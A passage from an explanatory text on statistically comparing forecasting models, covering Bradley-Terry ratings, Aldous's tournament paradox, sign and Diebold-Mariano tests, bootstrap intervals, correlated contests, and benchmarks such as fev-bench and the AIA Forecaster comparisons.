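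Bradley-Terry ratings therefore also depend on which models are compared. In the five-task example, A has 6 wins, B has 7 and C has 2. The fitted ratings give B a 58% chance of beating A, although A won three of their five contests. They give A a 78% chance of beating C, although A won 60% of those contests. The formula also cannot represent a cycle, because if A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, A's must be above C's. For the three models at the start of this section, all the ratings are equal and every predicted chance is 50%.

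*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models that build interactive dashboards, reports that Bradley-Terry ratings and average win rates rank its eight models in the same order. This is weak evidence that the order is robust. Comparing every pair once on each of the 120 tasks would have given 3,360 results, and the benchmark used 3,325. With so few missing, the two methods were very unlikely to produce different orders. The paper's other checks are more informative. Giving every topic equal weight swapped two models with similar ratings, and removing one topic at a time moved no model by more than two places.

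The two methods can differ substantially when many contests are missing. Suppose a strong model S beats a weak model T in 90% of their contests. Model X has been compared only with S and won half the time, while model Y has been compared only with T and won 80% of the time. Y has the higher average win rate, 80% against 50%. But Bradley-Terry ratings put X level with S, so X's odds of beating T are 9 to 1, while Y's are only 4 to 1. X's odds of beating Y are therefore 9 to 4, a 69% chance.

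This adjustment for the strength of opponents is the main reason to use Bradley-Terry ratings when models join at different times. However, X and Y have never been compared directly, so the 69% depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply. If X does well against S only because X is good at the kind of task where S is weak, the prediction could be badly wrong. The ratings also do not correct for a model that skips tasks it would have lost.

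### Aldous's tournament paradox

The best of several hundred forecasters may almost never finish first, even if the better of two usually wins. Aldous (2021) showed this in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* by simulating tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each value. The forecaster with the lowest total Brier score won.

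Each forecaster had an error size σ. On a question with true probability p, they reported p + σ or p − σ with equal chance, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Apart from the effect of that limit, the expected total score is

Σ p(1 − p) + 100σ².

The sum is 16.75 for every model, so an error size of 0.1 loses one point on average and an error size of 0.3 loses nine.

In contests between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually won, as expected. A forecaster who always reported the true probabilities had a better total than one with σ = 0.05 in 73% of tournaments, and than one with σ = 0.1 in 87%. A forecaster with σ = 0.1 beat one with σ = 0.2 in 92%.

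Aldous then simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters whose error sizes were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, with an error size near 0.1, and the most accurate forecasters never won. When he raised all the error sizes by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, the more accurate forecasters soon became the most likely winners again, but the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one would intuitively expect.

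The most accurate forecasters give almost the same probabilities, so their total scores are almost the same, and as a group they have little more chance of finishing first than one of them would alone. Less accurate forecasters differ from one another, and a few happen to err toward the actual outcomes on most questions. If there are enough less accurate forecasters, the luckiest one scores better than all of the most accurate ones.

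The more rivals a perfect forecaster has, the more likely it is that at least one beats it by chance. In a simpler case, where all 100 events have a true probability of 0.5, a forecaster who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has a better total than a perfect forecaster only about 14% of the time. With ten such rivals, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is 77%.

The paradox concerns who has the best total score in a single tournament, not who has the best win rate. Suppose seven forecasters, with error sizes from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, met in many tournaments, and each comparison of two total scores counted as one contest. By Aldous's figures, the perfect forecaster would have an average win rate of 92%, and the one with an error size of 0.1 would have 67%. Yet in the field of 300, forecasters with error sizes near 0.1 finish first far more often than near-perfect ones.

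In this model, counting wins on single questions would not help find the best forecaster. A rival's report is above the true probability half the time and below it half the time, and the higher report wins whenever the event occurs. The perfect forecaster therefore wins exactly half of the questions against any rival with a positive error size, however large.

Aldous warns that his model is simplified. It assumes forecasters' errors are independent, but real forecasters often rely on the same incomplete evidence and so tend to be wrong in the same direction. Less accurate forecasters would then differ less from one another, so it would be less likely that one of them was exceptionally lucky. The result also depends on the kind of error. If every inaccurate forecaster reported probabilities that were too high, the most accurate forecaster would have a comparatively large chance of winning,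 because all the others would do badly whenever fewer events than expected occurred.

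## How strong is the evidence in a win rate, and what is it evidence of?

A model that wins 60 of 100 contests may be better than its rival, or it may have been lucky. How likely luck is to produce such a win rate depends on the number of contests and how closely related they are. Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, the result applies only to that rival and to series like the ones in the comparison.

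### The sign test

The sign test starts by assuming that the two models are evenly matched, so each contest is like a fair coin toss. If the contests are independent, the number of wins in n contests has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. With 100 contests, these are 50 and 5. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads with probability 0.0284. Since the rival could equally have won 60, the usual test doubles this figure to get a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Analysts usually drop ties before applying the test, because a tie favors neither model.

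A confidence interval also shows how large the advantage could be. For an observed win rate W, an approximate 95% interval is

W ± 1.96 √(W(1 − W)/n).

For 60 wins in 100, this gives 50.4% to 69.6%. The exact binomial interval is 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes 50%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of contests. For win rates near 50%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 385 contests, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. If a model's true win rate is 55%, 385 contests give a significant result only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 contests.

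### Related contests

Contests are rarely independent. A model that handles one product's sales well tends to win on that product week after week, so its twentieth win there adds much less evidence than its first. Suppose each series contributes m contests and the correlation between any two results from the same series is ρ. Then n contests are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 observations in 50 series of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the observations are worth about 150 independent ones. A win rate of 60% then has an interval of 52% to 68%, instead of the 57% to 63% that the raw count suggests.

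A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. It would arise if the model's long-run win rate varied across series with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Longer series would help little, because even with unlimited observations the 50 series would be equivalent to only 50/0.3, or 167, independent contests. Spreading the same 1,000 observations over 100 series of 10 would make them equivalent to 270.

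Contests in different series can also be correlated. A heat wave raises electricity demand in neighboring regions on the same days, and a model that misses it loses in all of them. Bosse and colleagues, whose software computes p-values for pairs of models, warn that such correlation makes the tests too likely to find a difference. They suggest averaging over related forecasts before testing, for example over all forecasts made on one date. If the series differ in scale, the analyst can compute a win rate instead of an average score for each date and treat the dates as the independent units.

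### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. Shchur and colleagues use it on the 100 tasks in fev-bench:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per model, and enter each model's average error.
2. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the pairwise win rate from the drawn rows.
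4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because each row keeps both models' errors on the same task together. An analyst with many observations per series would resample whole series, keeping each one's observations together.

For a win rate over independent tasks, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the binomial formula. The bootstrap is still useful because the same draws also give intervals for skill scores, which have no such simple formula. In fev-bench, the intervals separate Chronos-2 from the other models but don't settle whether TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 is second.

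A benchmark with 21 models has 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 10 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Shchur and colleagues mention the Nemenyi test, which controls for this, but prefer intervals because the test is often too conservative and doesn't show the size of a difference.

*TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) used the same bootstrap for a forecasting model from Huawei. Under the scaled quantile loss, the model beat Chronos-2 on 56% of the fev-bench tasks. The binomial interval for 56 wins in 100 is 46% to 66%, so this result does not show which model is better. On point forecasts, its win rate was 65%, with an interval of 56% to 74%.

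Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the tasks are not independent. Si Salem and colleagues count only 56 families of datasets behind the 100 tasks, since many tasks use the same data at different frequencies. For example, three tasks forecast the M5 competition's sales by day, week and month. In GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, 97 tasks come from 28 datasets. If the families were equal in size and results within a family had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks to about 56. Unequal families would lower both figures. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single tasks.

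### The Diebold-Mariano test

The sign test's null hypothesis is that the median score difference is zero, and the Diebold-Mariano test's is that the mean difference is zero. The median and mean can have opposite signs, as they did in the simulation of overconfident forecasts.

Let dₜ be model A's score minus model B's on date t, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over T dates. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is

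DM = d̄ / √(V/T), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart, and h is the number of steps ahead that the models forecast. The covariances matter because the same unexpected events cause errors in forecasts for overlapping periods. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the calculation as essentially a robust t-statistic.

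Suppose 100 weekly differences have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring correlation gives a statistic of 2.0, which is significant. If the forecasts are for two weeks ahead and neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.5, V doubles and the statistic falls to 1.4, which is not significant.

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, designed the test to work with almost any measure of accuracy. Forecast errors do not need to follow a normal distribution or average zero, and they may be correlated over time and between the two forecasters. However, the score differences must have a mean, variance and pattern of correlation that are stable over time, and the correlation must fade as dates get further apart. These conditions may not hold if one model is better in calm periods and worse in turbulent ones.

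The estimate of V can also be negative in short samples, which leaves the statistic undefined. If ten differences alternate between 3 and −1, then γ₀ is 4 and γ₁ is −3.6, so the estimate of V for forecasts two steps ahead is −3.2. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that negative estimates are frequent at sample sizes that forecasters use.

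Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. A significant result concerns the forecasts a model issued over a certain period. A retailer who retrains the model next year and still relies on that result is assuming that the new forecasts will compare with the rival's in the same way.

To use the test on many unlike series, an analyst can divide each series' average difference by its scaling factor and treat each series as one observation. If the series are independent, the statistic is then

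√n × (mean scaled difference) / (standard deviation of the scaled differences).

The factor √n explains why the test flags trivial differences in very large collections. With 100 series, the mean difference must be about 20% of the standard deviation to be significant. With the 30,490 series of the M5 competition, about 1% is enough. The same happens with the sign test, where a win rate of 50.6% over 30,490 independent series is significant. At this size, the p-value is a poor guide to whether the difference matters, so the analyst should look at the size of the difference and its interval.

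### Paired tests on yes-or-no questions

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report mean Brier scores, win rates and paired p-values side by side in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses language models to search the news and estimate the probability of an event. To compare two forecasters, they take the difference in Brier score on each question and shift the differences so that they average zero. They then draw 10,000 bootstrap samples from the shifted differences to estimate how often chance would produce a mean difference as large as the observed one.

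Pairing matters because questions vary greatly in difficulty. Even if one forecaster is slightly better than another on every question, the intervals around their mean scores may overlap heavily. Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's on each question removes the shared difficulty and can reveal the small advantage.

The table shows four of their comparisons. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and o3 is a language model from OpenAI. The sign test p-values are calculated from the win rates and assume that the questions are independent.

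| Comparison | Questions | Mean Brier scores | Win rate of the first | p-value, mean difference | p-value, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster and market price | 1,610 | 0.126 and 0.111 | 76.6% | 0.057 | below 0.001 |
| o3 and superforecasters | 76 | 0.110 and 0.074 | 64.5% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters | 76 | 0.075 and 0.074 | 30.3% | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| o3 and AIA Forecaster | 498 | 0.122 and 0.108 | 48.4% | 0.003 | 0.5 |

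Against the superforecasters, o3 won more questions but had the worse mean score, and both differences are significant at the 5% level. In the last row, the two forecasters won about equally often, but o3's mean score was clearly worse.

Against the market price, the AIA Forecaster won more than three quarters of the questions but had the worse mean score. Its average loss must therefore have been more than three times as large as its average win. Alur and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely cause is the system's last step, which pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5. Suppose the market gives an event a 4% chance and the system lowers this to 2%. If the event does not happen, the system wins by 0.0012. If the event happens, the system loses by 0.039, about 32 times as much.

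The 1,610 questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 322 prediction markets, each asked about at five different dates. The five questions about a market have the same outcome, but the bootstrap draws them separately. If score differences from the same market had a correlation of 0.3, the questions would be worth about 730 independent ones. The p-value of 0.057 would then rise to about 0.14 if it is one-sided, or 0.20 if it is two-sided. The win rate would remain far above 50% even if each market counted only once.

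A large p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good. Alur and colleagues describe their system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but a comparison on 76 questions can fail to detect a considerable difference. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their mean Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most about δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 76 questions, two standard deviations can be as much as 0.023, nearly a third of the superforecasters' score. Alur and colleagues' larger comparisons, with 498 and 602 questions, are better evidence. The system had slightly better mean scores than the superforecasters in both, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.09.

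### Which series the result represents

Counting every observation equally is also a choice of weights, as the earlier example of hourly and daily sources showed. In a collection of 900 retail series and 100 energy series, the win rate mostly measures performance on the retail series. If a model wins 55% of the retail series and 20% of the energy series, the first figure is more relevant to a grocery chain and the second to a power company.

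In fev-bench, the three M5 tasks contain about 90,000 of the 125,344 series that Si Salem and colleagues count. If every series counted equally, a model could win 60% of the M5 series, lose 70% of the others, and still have a win rate of 52%. Fev-bench weights each task equally instead, so the three M5 tasks make up only 3% of the total weight.

The bootstrap does not correct an unsuitable mix of series, because its samples come from the same tasks and so have the same mix on average. The interval accounts for the chance variation in drawing these 100 tasks from a larger population of similar tasks. Shchur and colleagues chose public datasets to cover several fields of application, not at random, so the interval doesn't account for the difference between these datasets and a company's own sales records.

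Changing the mix of tasks can change the order of the models. TabPFN-TS has the fourth-best skill score on the full fev-bench but the second-best on a smaller version with 20 tasks. Scores also depend on the information available to the models. Chronos-2 can use additional data, such as promotions or weather, which most of its pretrained rivals ignore. On the 42 tasks where such data change over time, its skill score is 47.0% with them and 40.9% without them. A user who has only past values of the series should therefore expect a smaller advantage.

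### Relative and absolute skill

A model can beat a rival on 90% of targets because the rival is very bad. In the temperature example, the seasonal standard deviation is 5°C. Suppose two forecasters issue the correct seasonal mean every day, but one gives a standard deviation of 15°C and the other 30°C. The first has the better CRPS on more than 99% of days. Yet its expected CRPS is 4.2°C, compared with 2.8°C for the seasonal distribution, so its skill score against that simple baseline is −47%.

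This also happens in practice. In MacKay's World Cup tournament, about half of the top 15 to 20 forecasters did worse than someone who gave a win, a draw and a loss equal chances. Alur and colleagues found a similar problem in the original results of ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The best language model system overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on questions from prediction markets. Its prompt included the current market price, which alone would have scored 0.096, so the system would have done better by repeating that price.

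Comparing each model with a simple baseline reveals such cases. The baseline should be one that a user could easily adopt, such as a seasonal naive forecast or the market price. A win rate against the baseline has the same weaknesses as any other win rate, so the analyst also needs a skill score or another measure of how large the improvement is.

Neither average scores nor win rates show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur about as often as its forecasts imply. In QuantSightBench, for example, even the best model was overconfident. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's forecast intervals, can be checked without a second model, but the check needs enough data. With 100 independent outcomes, the coverage of a perfect 90% interval typically falls within six percentage points of 90%. The range is wider when the outcomes are related. Bosse and colleagues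 advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are so often correlated. They recommend plotting coverage at many levels instead.

Good overall coverage can also hide errors that cancel. If 90% intervals contain every outcome for half the series and 80% of outcomes for the other half, overall coverage is 90%. The analyst should therefore check coverage separately for different kinds of series and for calm and turbulent periods.

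A mean scaled score measures the size of the losses, which the win rate and coverage do not. Two models can have the same 90% coverage even if one misses by a little and the other by a factor of ten. Whether the better model is useful still depends on the decision. If a shop can order a product only in full truckloads, a forecast with 20% less average error has no value when it leads to the same order as the less accurate one.
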